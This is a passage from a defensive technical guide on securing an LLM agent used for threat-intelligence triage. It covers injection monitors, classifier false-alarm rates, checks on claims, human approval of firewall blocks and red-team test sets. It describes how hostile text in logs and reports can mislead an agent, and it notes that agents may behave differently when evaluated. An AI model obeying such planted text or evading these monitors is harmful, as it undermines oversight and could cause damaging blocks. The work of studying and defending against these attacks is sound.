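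XGBoost, a standard decision-tree method, gave the best balance, catching 93% of attacked sessions and wrongly flagging 7% of normal ones. On a dataset with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, similar methods caught 60% to 65% and wrongly flagged 21% to 31%. Even the better result may overstate the detector's accuracy, because every attacked session in the main dataset came from one model and the normal sessions came from eight. The detector could have partly learned to recognise that model's style. The detector also works only after a session ends.

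*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan et al., 2025) learns from past runs which tools an agent normally calls first and which it can call in either order. It splits each run into short units, and a model summarises the conditions under which each unit normally occurs. A new run fails the check if it contains an unfamiliar unit, or a familiar one under the wrong conditions.

Liu and colleagues tested this on two simulated agents, one directing patients to clinics and one handling purchase requests. With the model DeepSeek-V3, the system caught 96% of the clinic agent's abnormal runs and 93% of the purchasing agent's. Without the learned rules, the same model caught only 78% and 76%. The published scores imply that the system also flagged about 10 of 300 normal runs for the clinic agent and 21 of 300 for the purchasing agent.

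Liu and colleagues also tried the system on a technology company's vulnerability-detection agent, which is closer to CTI work. A red team tampered with the agent's sequence of steps, in one case making it write its report before verifying the finding. The system detected 132 of 140 such changes, but Liu and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for this test.

A CTI agent's normal behaviour will change whenever the team changes the model, the prompt or a tool, so the team has to relearn the baseline each time. If hostile text is already influencing the agent during that period, the attack will become part of the baseline. Levine and colleagues treat deviations as leads to investigate, not as evidence of an attack, and advise against raising a security alert just because costs rise.

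### Comparing each call with the task

According to *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025), successful indirect injections often exploit a gap between what the user asked for and the tool calls that follow. A monitor can therefore compare each requested call with the task that started the run and flag calls that don't serve it.

For the example agent, ordinary software can make part of this comparison. The run at 02:14 started with an alert about the accounts laptop, so any attempt to search for payroll records or edit an old report is outside the task. When the task is a free-form request from an analyst, a second model has to judge whether a call fits the request. As in AgentSys, that model should not receive the untrusted text.

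*PromptSleuth* (2025) looks for a change in the intended task, an approach that depends less on how an attack is worded. It also tested several defences that add warnings or markers to the prompt. On the paper's hardest examples, these defences blocked 83% to 90% of harmless inputs and still missed 31% to 38% of attacks.

Comparing tool calls with the task can't catch an agent that does its assigned task but reaches the wrong answer. The example agent's task is to decide whether an alert is harmless, so marking a real intrusion as harmless still fits the task. A vague task also weakens the check, because almost any call fits a request to "deal with" an alert.

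### Decoy credentials and records

A team can also plant decoys for its own agent, such as fake keys or records. The monitor needs a list of the decoys and the access logs of the systems around them, and it raises an alert whenever a decoy is used.

The team could leave a fake SIEM key in a file on the agent's machine. If malware like the LiteLLM backdoor stole the key and the attackers tried it, the SIEM would raise an alert even though the model had done nothing unusual. The team could also put a fake restricted report in the store, containing a domain that appears nowhere else. If that domain turned up in an outside lookup, private reports would probably be leaking.

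Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar test for services that handle several customers' data. The operator places a unique made-up string in one customer's context, then checks whether it appears in answers given to other customers.

Decoys should cause few false alarms, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use one, but they detect very few problems. A decoy report won't reveal the theft of a real report if the attacker leaves the decoy alone, and decoys can't detect a false verdict. A decoy report could also mislead the team's own agent into blaming an attack on a group that doesn't exist. The team should write the decoy so that no normal search will return it, and treat any retrieval as an alert.

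### Classifiers and second models that read the inputs

Another approach is to check text before the agent reads it. A team can use an injection classifier, which is usually a small model trained to score text as harmless or hostile, or ask a general LLM to look for an attack in the text. A monitor's detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts it flags.

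False alarms can be rare on ordinary business text. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), which describes a contest to attack an email assistant, tested the contest's defences on 1,000 emails from the energy company Enron. A text classifier flagged none of them, and an LLM flagged 5.0%. Two versions of TaskTracker, which checks a model's internal activity for signs that its task has changed, flagged 4.0% and 5.7%. Combining the defences, so that an email was flagged if any one of them flagged it, raised the rate to 10%.

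Detectors do much worse on material unlike that in their original tests. *MUZZLE* (2026) tested several on attacks against web-browsing agents, and they detected attacks poorly when given full pages. Some improved when given only the injected text, but none caught more than about 60% of attacks, although all had near-perfect results in their original evaluations.

*LongPIBench* (2026) tested nine detectors on long documents, using an attack that falsely claims authority. The table gives the range across three tasks: reviewing papers, screening job applicants and summarising emails.

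| Detector | Harmless documents flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT and KAD | 100% | 0% |
| DeBERTa and EVD | 0% | 100% |
| DataSentinel | 77% to 100% | 0% to 14% |
| Attention Tracker | 35% to 43% | 0% to 21% |
| PIShield | 0% | 34% to 85% |
| Prompt Guard | 0% to 4% | 42% to 98% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41% to 95% | 0% |

Four of the nine detectors gave the same answer for every document, so they are useless here. None had low rates of both false positives and false negatives. Threat reports are also often long, and Shah's tests showed that log formatting alone can hide an attack from commercial guardrails. A team should therefore test a detector on its own logs and reports before relying on it.

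### When attack text is normal

Security teams have a further problem with these detectors, because much of the harmless material the teams handle describes attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested detectors on 1,472 harmless texts about subjects such as security, prompt injection and model instructions. Of these, 872 came from public collections of prompts and conversations, and the researchers wrote the other 600 to be especially difficult.

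| Detector | Attacks caught in the standard test | Harmless security-related texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 3.5% | 23% |
| Best detector trained by the researchers | About 99% | 38% |
| ProtectAI | 86% | 22% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94% | 80% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 37% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 42% | 18% |

The researchers trained their detector on the same collection as the standard test, so its 99% rate isn't directly comparable with the other products' rates. Its false alarm rates are more informative: it flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless texts but 31% of harmless security-related texts from public sources.

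Raising the score needed for an alert doesn't solve this. In one training run, the detector gave about a third of the harmless security-related texts a score of at least 0.9 out of 1. Shire and Kim tried every threshold on three detectors they had trained. None could keep good overall accuracy while flagging fewer than 10% of the public texts. Training on extra harmless examples nearly eliminated false alarms on the texts the researchers had written, but left many on the public ones.

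False alarms increased when the researchers wrapped some of the harmless texts in JSON, a common data format, buried them in other text or added an official-looking opening. Their best detector flagged 81% of these altered texts. Connectors often return logs as JSON, but the 81% covers all three changes and doesn't show the effect of JSON alone.

These stress tests mostly used requests and conversations, not logs or threat reports, so a CTI team may see different rates. But a CTI agent may read several reports a day that quote an injection.

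Rules about actions are less prone to this problem. A report can quote an attack at length without triggering Rule 2, as long as the agent doesn't try to contact a new service. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) also gives some support for checking behaviour. Its combined defences affected 5.7% of harmless retrieved texts, mostly technical documentation and similar material resembling instructions. Checking the model's response helped correct some of these mistakes.

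Levine and colleagues encountered a related problem with agents that score stored conversations. The conversations can contain injected text, but the agents can't call tools or act for a user, so Datadog evaluates these agents separately to avoid unnecessary alerts. The example agent can call tools, so its team can't ignore injected text altogether. The team can record the filter's score in the trace and alert only when a high score comes before an unusual action.

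This also lets the team reserve slow checks for the cases that need them. Zhang and colleagues recommend running simple software filters on everything and using an LLM only for risky or ambiguous cases.

### Ten misled runs in ten thousand

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Take a hypothetical team whose agent completes 10,000 runs a month, of which hostile text misleads 10. Its detector catches 90% of misled runs and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones:

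True alerts: 10 × 90% = 9

False alerts: 9,990 × 1% = 99.9, or about 100

Only about one alert in 12 is real, and the detector still misses one misled run. If each alert takes 15 minutes to check, the team spends about 27 hours a month on alerts, or three hours for every misled run it finds.

Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. The detector classifies 99.0% of the runs correctly, but one that never raised an alert would classify 99.9% correctly. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore recommends judging detectors at low false-alarm rates.

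The next table applies some measured rates to the same hypothetical month. The rates come from other kinds of agents, so the table shows only the effect of attacks being rare.

| Detector | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zavrak's XGBoost detector | 9.3 | 709 | 1.3% |
| TraceAegis, clinic test | 9.6 | 333 | 2.8% |
| Hypothetical, 1% false alarms | 9 | 100 | 8% |
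| Hypothetical, 0.1% false alarms | 9 | 10 | 47% |

In the original clinic test, about 97% of TraceAegis's alerts were correct, but that figure depended on roughly half of the test runs being abnormal.

A false-positive rate measured per text can also mislead a team that counts false alerts per run. If the agent reads ten texts per run and a filter wrongly flags 1% of texts, the filter will flag about 9.6% of normal runs, assuming its errors are independent. The hypothetical team would then get about 955 false alerts a month.

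Requiring two detectors to agree can sharply reduce the number of false alerts. If each catches 90% of misled runs and flags 1% of normal ones, and their errors are independent, together they give about eight true alerts and one false one. In practice their errors will overlap, especially if both are content filters, because a single report that quotes an attack can set off both. A content filter and an action rule should overlap less, because reading that report doesn't normally lead the agent to contact a new service.

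## Checking findings and approving actions

Monitors look for signs that someone has misled the agent. But an agent can also misread genuine evidence, and its trace then looks normal. The team therefore has to check the agent's conclusions as well as its behaviour, and decide which conclusions can lead to action without human approval.

### Errors that need no attacker

In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 28 CTI tasks, such as naming the malware family behind an incident or choosing a patch. The roughly 54,000 test items, some used for several tasks, came from four public benchmarks and from databases that CTI teams use, including VirusTotal and the US vulnerability catalogue. Eight of the models were general-purpose, such as GPT-5, and seven specialised in security. The paper calls the security models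 agents, though most are models with extra training.

| Type of failure | Example from the study | General models | Security models ("agents") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | A Microsoft bulletin listed many flaws, and GPT-5 concluded that attackers had used all of them in one campaign. | 20.4% | 11.6% |
| Contradictory knowledge | Some advisories said a patch had ended an attack and others warned that the intruders' tools remained. The model accepted the reassuring version. | 35.9% | 26.4% |
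| Weak generalisation | A model expected ordinary single-victim ransomware and missed an attack spreading through a supplier. | 33.7% | 31.1% |

These are shares of all test items, and one item can show several failures, so the columns don't add up to an error rate. The rates are also rough. Many tasks had no single right answer, so the researchers scored outputs by their similarity to reference texts and inspected fewer than 1.5% of items by hand. A correct answer in unusual words could have counted as a failure.

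GPT-5's accuracy was 0.712 at attributing incidents to campaigns and 0.892 at linking activity to known groups.

More recent models still make many mistakes. In September 2026, Vasan and colleagues published tests of three models that looked for malicious indicators in 45 sandbox reports. Two analysts had labelled 1,472 indicators in the reports. The last row shows a simple rule that reports everything the malware created or changed.

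| Method | Indicators reported | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 470 | 365 | 78% | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | 508 | 363 | 71% | 25% |
| GLM 5.2 | 912 | 461 | 51% | 31% |
| Simple rule | 3,587 | 1,472 | 41% | 100% |

The low recall is less serious than it looks, because many of the missed indicators were nearly identical file paths. The wrong indicators matter more, because partners may block them. The models also invented links between items when they wrote STIX files. Of the 67 links GPT-5.5 included, 38 were correct. Every file was valid STIX, so a format check would not have caught the wrong links.

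Rating severity is difficult too. *Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination* (Wang, Kurfalı and Iacovazzi, 2026) tested eight models on rating shared MISP events as high, medium or low. Even after training on 1,136 rated events, the models reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of only 0.40 to 0.58. A program that always answered "low" would have matched the experts' ratings on 68% of the test events.

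High scores on security quizzes don't reliably predict how well a model will do this work. Palmieri and colleagues cite a multiple-choice test in which GPT-4o scored 91% and 30 human experts averaged 72%. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on a task from real analysts' work, choosing which articles deserved investigation. Given short descriptions, GPT-4o found almost all the relevant articles, but only 36% of those it accepted were relevant. GPT-4o is an old model, so the gap between the two tests matters more than either score.

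### Checking a claim against its sources

The first check is that every claim cites a specific record. "Threat reports link this domain to the malware" is too vague. The agent should give the report's identifier, the field or passage, and the exact words it relies on.

Software then opens the record and looks for those words. This catches invented records and altered values, but it doesn't detect when the agent has misunderstood the words. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model reported a commit ID, which identifies a version of source code, as the hash of a malicious file. Both can be strings of 40 hexadecimal digits, so a format check would also have accepted it.

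An outside database can help check findings. Chen and colleagues built a system that checks its drafts against sources such as VirusTotal and then passes them to experts. According to their results table, the system raised indicator precision by two to five percentage points, depending on the model, although they report 26 points in the text. With GPT-4o, extraction took about four times as long.

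A model can also cite real evidence but draw the wrong conclusion from it. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a benchmark of invented insider-threat cases, includes a user, Chris, whose login someone had stolen. Claude Opus 4.6 compared the unfamiliar device with Chris's usual one, found that he was working normally at the same time, and cleared him. Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 cited the evidence that cleared him but still marked him as suspicious.

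Researchers disagree about whether a second model can check the reasoning. Chen and colleagues report over 95% agreement between experts and a model that graded written reports, after two rounds of corrections on about 100 examples. Meng and colleagues distrust such judges because models tend to rationalise their own outputs. When GPT-5 alone classified the failures in their study, it attributed 14.4% of them to memorised patterns, while human annotators attributed 7.6%. Both results may be right, because grading a report is a different task from explaining an error. A cautious team can use a second model to flag doubtful findings without relying on it to resolve the doubts.

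Meng and colleagues propose another test, which changes details that shouldn't affect the answer and asks the model again:

consistency = number of altered versions with the same answer / number of altered versions

Suppose the example agent blames a certain group for the attack on the accounts laptop. The software creates five versions of the case, each with one incidental detail changed, such as the victim's industry or country. If the agent names the same group in three of the five, its consistency is 3/5 = 0.6, and a team with a threshold of 0.8 would send the case to an analyst. Combining the answers from such versions raised GPT-5's campaign attribution score from 0.712 to 0.760. The researchers also treat dates as incidental, which seems risky for addresses, because an address that served malware in March may have a new owner by June. The check also fails to catch a mistake that the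 model repeats in every version.

### Counting sources and stating confidence

The next check counts independent sources for each claim, after removing copies. Suppose the agent links the domain the laptop contacted to a malware family, and has four documents about the domain: a blog post, a commercial feed, the partner bank's report and the team's own firewall log. The feed entry cites the blog, so those two count as one source. The bank describes an intrusion on its own network, so its report is a second source. The firewall log confirms the contact but doesn't identify the malware. The claim about the malware family therefore has two independent sources.

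Software can find copies by following citations and comparing text, but it will miss a careful paraphrase. Source credibility scores help decide how much weight to give each remaining source.

The agent should then state its confidence on a fixed scale, with software setting the highest level the evidence allows. The team could use a scale like this for judgements such as the malware's family:

| Confidence | Minimum evidence | STIX value |
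|---|---|---|
| High | Two independent sources, including one that the attacker could not have written, and no unresolved contradiction | 85 |
| Medium | Two independent sources, or one that the attacker could not have written | 50 |
| Low | Anything weaker | 15 |

The numbers come from the STIX standard's conversion table. The model may choose any confidence level up to the maximum the software allows. Under these rules, the malware family gets medium confidence, however certain the agent sounds.

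### Safeguards on blocking

A correct finding can still lead to a harmful block, so the software that changes the firewall needs its own limits.

The first is a list of addresses that the agent may never block, such as the company's own servers, its login service and its payroll provider. With 192.0.2.60 on that list, the mistaken payroll block would have failed even after the analyst approved it. The software has to compare whole ranges, because a block on 192.0.2.0/24 would include the payroll address without naming it. Someone has to keep the list current because providers change addresses. The agent must not have permission to edit it. An attacker can exploit the list by running malware from a service on it, and the team then has to respond in another way, such as by disconnecting the infected machine.

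Every block also needs an expiry date. A team that adds five blocks a day and never removes any has 1,825 after a year. If each lasts seven days, about 35 are active at a time, and a mistaken block that nobody notices ends within a week. Renewing a block should require new evidence, not the agent's earlier report.

The third safeguard limits how many systems one decision can affect. Before blocking an address, the software counts how many of the company's machines have used it in the past 30 days. If the count exceeds a limit of, say, 20, the software holds the proposal for a second approver. A daily total is also necessary, because hostile text could lead the agent to make many small proposals. The count is only a rough measure of harm, since a single machine may process all the company's payments. Blocks that affect such machines should always require a second approver.

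### What needs a person, and what the person needs

Approval is most useful where a mistake would be expensive or hard to reverse. This is one reasonable division for the example agent if the team later lets it do more than propose blocks:

| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Look up the address or domain in the alert | Software, within the agent's tool permissions |
| Close an alert as harmless | Software if a record the intruder could not have written supports it, otherwise an analyst |
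| Disconnect one ordinary laptop | An analyst, or software under a narrow emergency rule |
| Block an address or domain for the whole company | The analyst on duty |
| Share an indicator with partners | An analyst who may read every source behind it |
| Disable an administrator's account, or exceed the system limit | Two people |

A person needs to approve a report before it is shared, partly because models are poor at deciding what to remove. Vasan and colleagues added 92 details identifying invented victims to four incident reports. When the prompt prioritized the report's usefulness, GPT-5.5 left in 10 of these details and Opus 4.8 left in 8. When the prompt prioritized privacy, GPT-5.5 left in only one but also removed 50 values that identified nobody. The reviewer should therefore see both what the model removed and what it kept.

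Before approving a block, the reviewer needs to see the original log line beside the agent's summary, with any text that an outsider could have written marked. The screen should also show where the proposed address first appeared, the evidence against the finding, the number of machines affected and the expiry date. Software should choose the log lines, because a misled model could select only those that support its conclusion. In the payroll case, the analyst approved the block 2 minutes 38 seconds after the agent proposed it, which was enough time to notice a web visitor's sentence naming a new address if the screen had shown it.

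### How much a human check is worth

People may not use the evidence they are shown. The professionals in Ranade and colleagues' 2021 study believed most of the fake reports they read, although a reviewer who can open the logs should do better. Crowley worries about a worse case, in which the reviewer has the evidence but lacks the expertise to interpret it.

Analysts do express doubts about AI. Of the 18 practitioners surveyed by Vasan and colleagues, 14 lacked confidence that it would handle sharing correctly. But neither that survey nor the 2021 study followed analysts through a long shift of approvals, so they don't show how quickly this caution fades. The workload gives some idea of the pressure. Take a company with 3,000 alerts a day, about the figure Fuchs gives for enterprises, and suppose that 30% of them lead to a proposal:

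3,000 × 30% = 900 proposals

900 × 5 minutes = 75 hours of review a day

Two analysts working eight-hour shifts have 16 hours in total, or just over a minute per proposal. They would have little choice but to approve most proposals based on the summary alone. At a company with 100 alerts, the same calculation gives 30 proposals, which one person can review in two and a half hours.

A team can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by mixing in a few proposals that it knows are wrong and that the firewall will refuse even if a reviewer approves them. If the reviewers reject 14 of 20, they catch about 70% of such errors. If that rate falls late in the shift, that would be a good reason to send them fewer proposals rather than ask for a second click, which would only add to their work.

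### An address shared by thousands of sites

Suppose that 203.0.113.45, the address in the 02:14 alert, belongs to a content delivery network, a company that serves many customers' websites from the same machines. The attacker is one of its thousands of customers, and the example agent proposes blocking the address.

1. The evidence checks pass. The firewall log confirms that the laptop contacted the address eleven times, and two independent sources connect the domain with the malware.
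2. The address isn't on the never-block list, so the software counts who uses it. In the past 30 days, 212 of the company's machines have visited 31 sites there, including a supplier's ordering page. The limit is 20, so the software holds the proposal.
3. The software looks for a narrower option. Only the accounts laptop has asked for the suspicious domain, so blocking the domain would affect one machine.
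4. The analyst sees both options beside the log lines, blocks the domain for seven days and disconnects the laptop.
5. The STIX record lists the domain and leaves out the address. Otherwise partners might block the supplier's page on their own networks.

Blocking the domain wouldn't stop malware that connects directly to the address or switches to another domain, so the analyst also disconnects the laptop. The agent must not treat the other 31 sites as the attacker's. Meng and colleagues describe a model that attributed two separate campaigns to one attacker because both used the same public attack script and, for a time, the same hosting company.

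### Whether an agent should act alone

The argument for autonomous response starts with speed and volume. Meng and colleagues note that people reported more than 48,000 software vulnerabilities in 2025 and argue that relying on human analysts alone is becoming infeasible. Wang and colleagues cite work by Baral and colleagues on an agent meant to stop attacks in real time without waiting for a person. In some organisations, analysts never get to many of the alerts, so without an autonomous agent those alerts would realistically get no response. An agent may also notice what a person misses. One of Chen and colleagues' analysts had read several articles about an attack on MikroTik routers without spotting that many of the devices shipped with a blank administrator password, a detail the system included in its draft.

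Palmieri and colleagues disagree, and recommend that models help with collection and triage while analysts stay responsible for verification, reporting and decision support. Their main reason is that hallucination has rarely been measured in practice. More than twenty of the 74 studies they reviewed named it as a concern, but only one measured it from start to finish in a working intelligence system. That study found a 4% rate under favourable conditions that others can't reproduce. Vasan and colleagues also conclude that every step they tested needs expert supervision. The AI Now Institute goes further and would keep agents that read untrusted data out of security decisions.

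None of this evidence measures automatic blocking directly. The sceptics' studies cover reading and writing intelligence, where a few hours' delay often does little harm, while the case for autonomy is strongest for an attack already under way. The choice depends on the cost of waiting and the cost of a wrong action. If the agent is right with probability p, acting at once is worthwhile when

p × cost of waiting > (1 − p) × cost of a wrong action

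With p = 0.8, acting is justified only if waiting would do more than a quarter of the harm of a wrong action. Disconnecting the accounts laptop at 02:14 easily meets that test, because a mistake would leave one employee without a computer until morning, while an intruder could reach other machines in the meantime. Blocking the shared address doesn't meet it, because a mistake would cut off 212 machines and the team has a less disruptive way to stop the malware.

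The weak point in this calculation is p, because an attacker who learns that the agent disconnects machines automatically can plant evidence to make it do so. The agent's record on ordinary alerts is then a poor guide to how often it will be right. The emergency rule should therefore cover only ordinary laptops, allow no more than a few disconnections per hour, and require evidence from a record the attacker could not have written. On present evidence, other blocks should wait for an analyst's approval, provided there are few enough proposals for the analyst to read.

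## Testing the agent and recovering when it has been misled

Neither the example agent nor the analyst who approved the payroll block caught the sentence that led to it. A team can look for such weaknesses in advance by attacking its own agent with harmless text. The team also needs a plan for undoing the damage when an attack succeeds anyway.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), co-written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends both testing and recovery. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent that reads restricted reports and proposes company-wide blocks hardly fits that description, so a CTI team that runs one is operating outside the official advice and has more reason than most to test it.

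### A test set from the team's own workflow

The team starts by listing every place where text from outsiders can reach the agent: each log field, each type of file and each source of reports. For each place, it writes a harmless test input and decides which wrong outcome would count as a successful attack. Software must be able to check for that outcome, because nobody will read hundreds of assessments after every update.

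| Where the test text goes | What it tries to cause | Outcome that counts as a success for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Username in a failed login | An invented case number in the assessment | The number appears in the case-number field. |
| User agent in a web request | A block on an address the team owns | The proposal names that address. |
| Comment in a malicious script | An abandoned analysis | The run ends with no verdict and no "not analysed" mark. |
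| Blog post about a test domain | A false belief that the domain is harmless | The agent closes the alert. |
| Description in a partner's STIX record | A looser sharing label | The agent's new record has a looser label than the partner's. |
| A connector's tool description | An extra call to a dummy tool | The call appears in the trace. |

The check in the first row covers only one field because the agent may legitimately quote a suspicious username elsewhere in its assessment. Searching the whole text would count that quotation as a successful attack.

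The team should enter the test text at its source. To test the username field, the team attempts a login on a test server with the text as the username and lets the SIEM collect the record, since the SIEM may shorten or rename the field. The test should use copies of the agent, its store and its firewall. Otherwise a false blog post written for a test could end up in the real report store and mislead the agent months later.

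Test cases should also look like ordinary work. The agencies warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so a username containing the word "test" could give a falsely reassuring result. The wording should vary, from blunt instructions to false approvals and plausible cover stories. Combining six places, four styles of text and five alerts gives 120 attack cases.

The test set also needs clean cases, because an agent could resist all 120 attacks by sending every case to an analyst, which would save no work. The clean cases include the same alerts without the added text, real intrusions that warrant a block, and legitimate reports that quote an attack.

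### Checking the set against OWASP and ATLAS

A team tends to test the attacks it has already thought of, and it can use published lists to find what it has missed. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten risks and comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes software security guidance. The right-hand column applies each risk to the example agent.

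| OWASP risk | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Text in an alert tries to change the task. |
| Tool misuse | Text in a report tries to get a restricted phrase into a permitted lookup. |
| Identity and privilege abuse | A run about the accounts laptop requests payroll records. |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | A connector update changes a tool's description. |
| Unexpected code execution | Text in a sample tries to make the agent start a harmless program. |
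| Memory and context poisoning | One run saves a false report, and a later run looks up the same domain. |
| Insecure communication between agents | A forged message arrives in another agent's name. |
| Cascading failures | The reputation service returns the same wrong answer all day. |
| Exploitation of human trust | A reviewer receives a persuasive proposal that the team knows is wrong. |
| Rogue agents | With no hostile text present, the agent tries something outside its task. |

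The six tests in the earlier table cover only three or four of these risks. They don't include the two-run memory test, for example, which a team will probably have to write itself because, as Chu noted, benchmarks are lacking.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe all ten risks as things early adopters have already experienced, but they name an incident for only six. They name none for privilege abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or human trust. A team short of time could reasonably leave forged messages between agents until last, especially if it runs only one agent.

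MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is more detailed. It catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems, much as ATT&CK does for ordinary intrusions, and groups them under 16 tactics, such as gaining access, maintaining it and stealing data. Release 2026.07 marks which techniques apply to agents and rates each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realised. A team can filter for agent techniques, start with the realised ones, and record whether each has a test, needs one or can be ignored.

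Several MITRE ATLAS entries closely match the example agent. *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers content that an attacker leaves where an agent's tool will retrieve it. That content can be false information as well as instructions, so the entry covers the blog post. *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers altered tools, including those an agent reaches through MCP. *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers changes to an agent's memory or to the conversation it is working from.

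Ready-made tests are less advanced than the catalogue. MITRE (2026) has written its first scenarios for imitating attacks on AI systems and plans to add them to Caldera, its tool for rehearsing attacks. The scenarios include prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, but a chatbot test will not show whether an agent closes the wrong alert.

### What the public benchmarks can tell a CTI team

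For each attack case, the AgentDojo benchmark (Debenedetti et al., 2024) scores separately whether the agent finished its ordinary task and whether it carried out the planted instruction.

AgentDojo's fixed attacks now rarely succeed against the strongest models. In the multi-agent version that Peters-Gill and colleagues ran in 2026, the attacks succeeded at most 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. As in CTI work, the hostile text arrives through tool results during a task of several steps. But the benchmark's attacks aim to trigger actions such as sending an email or moving money, whereas a CTI agent can do its worst damage by making a wrong judgement.

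The benchmark *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents that run computer networks and read tickets, alerts, logs and internal procedures. The agent receives a task and one document, then picks one of six mock tools. Five read data or open a ticket, and the sixth changes a device's configuration.

Of the 130 scenarios, 40 are harmless, 40 contain blunt hostile instructions ("weak" attacks) and 40 contain plausible claims of authority ("strong" attacks), such as a fake approval or an emergency notice. In the other ten, a configuration change has been genuinely approved and the agent should make it. Shayoni and colleagues ran the scenarios on three small open models from 2023 and 2024 (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B). The table combines the three models' results.

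| Defence | Unsafe actions, weak attacks | Unsafe actions, strong attacks | Useful actions under attack | Approved changes made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 13.4% | 37.8% | 72.7% | 100% |
| The same, with a reminder after the document | 10.8% | 32.5% | 75.0% | Not tested |
| Tags around the document | 8.3% | 28.3% | 77.5% | Not tested |
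| Second call to the same model, without the document | 5.0% | 15.0% | 84.6% | Not tested |
| Ban on configuration changes | 5.0% | 5.0% | 94.2% | 0% |
| Policy gate | 0% | 0% | 99.2% | 100% |

The policy gate is ordinary software that allows a change only if a separate record confirms it. The record must show an approval, an open maintenance window and a change number. It must also list the same tool, device and configuration as the requested change. A fake approval in a ticket has no effect, because the gate never reads the ticket.

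The gate's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because none of the attacks came with a genuine approval record, so the gate was bound to stop every malicious change as long as its code worked. Shayoni and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on nobody tampering with those records. The benchmark does show how much the other defences let through, and that the ban looked safe but also blocked every legitimate change. All 12 attempts to obtain the network's layout succeeded under the ban, because it left the tool for reading that layout available.

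NetInjectBench is closer than AgentDojo to the example agent's work in what the agent reads, but not in what it decides. One group of attacks tries to get the agent to dismiss a security problem, but the agent has no tool for closing alerts. Banning configuration changes cut the unsafe rate in that group from 79% to 0%, so the unsafe action must have been a configuration change. Shayoni and colleagues did not score misleading explanations or test hostile text that arrives at a later step. A team can model its own test cases on both benchmarks, but a good score on either is weak evidence that an agent will recognise an intrusion.

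### What a clean result means

A team should always report attack success together with task success, the share of tasks the agent completes correctly. A result of no successful attacks could come from an excellent agent or from the configuration ban. Refusals and unreadable answers should count as failed tasks, or an agent that breaks down on difficult cases will look better than it is.

Even a perfect result leaves room for failure. If an attack really works with probability p, the chance that it fails in 100 independent trials is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 100 times. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

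(1 − p)^100 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295, or about 3%

| Independent trials without a success | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. (Shayoni and colleagues use a slightly more cautious formula, which gives an upper limit of 1.58% for their 240 trials instead of 1.24%.) A 3% success rate matters when attackers can easily try many times, because sending 100 hostile requests would give them a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

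The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a team runs 20 texts five times each and sees no success. If every text either always works or never does, the repeats add nothing, so the team has only 20 independent trials and the limit is 14%. Repeats are still worthwhile because a model can answer the same prompt differently, but the team usually learns more from new texts and new alerts.

These limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test set. Attackers who adapt have defeated most published defences, and Chhabra and colleagues cite a 50% success rate against eight of them. A fixed test set therefore gives only a lower bound on the risk.

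### When to run the tests again

A test result applies only to the combination of model, prompt and connectors that was tested. With the same safety instructions in the prompt, Llama3.1-8B took an unsafe action in 3 of NetInjectBench's 80 attack cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 51. A team that switched from Llama to Qwen would have made its agent much less safe without changing the prompt.

A prompt edit can have a similar effect. One added sentence made the agents in Shah's log tests much safer, and somebody tidying the prompt could remove such a sentence without knowing what it does. A connector update can introduce a new tool description or pass on a log field that the old version dropped. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise testing agents under changes in tools, models and access, and repeating the tests throughout development. A provider can also change the model behind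 a general name, so the team should run the test set on a schedule as well.

Running the same cases before and after a change makes the comparison more sensitive. Only the cases where the two versions differ matter. Suppose the new version fails 12 cases that the old one passed, and passes 2 that the old one failed. McNemar's test, which Shayoni and colleagues use to compare defences, gives:

(|12 − 2| − 1)² / (12 + 2) = 81 / 14 = 5.8

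If the result is above 3.84, the team should hold the update, because a value that high is unlikely to arise by chance at the usual 95% level. With 8 and 4 cases, the result is 0.75, which could easily be chance. The team should still read the eight new failures, because one of them may be an attack that matters.

### Stopping the agent and keeping the evidence

The agencies advise organisations to develop and test procedures "to detect, contain and recover from agent compromise". The steps here are one way for a CTI team to follow this advice.

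In the payroll block example, suppose the agent also saved its assessment in the report store, and at 07:00 an analyst shared a STIX indicator with partners that listed 192.0.2.60 as the malware's controller. At 08:30 the accounts department complains, and an analyst confirms that the address belongs to the payroll provider. The analyst notes the rule and its run number, then immediately removes the block so that staff can use the payroll system while the investigation continues.

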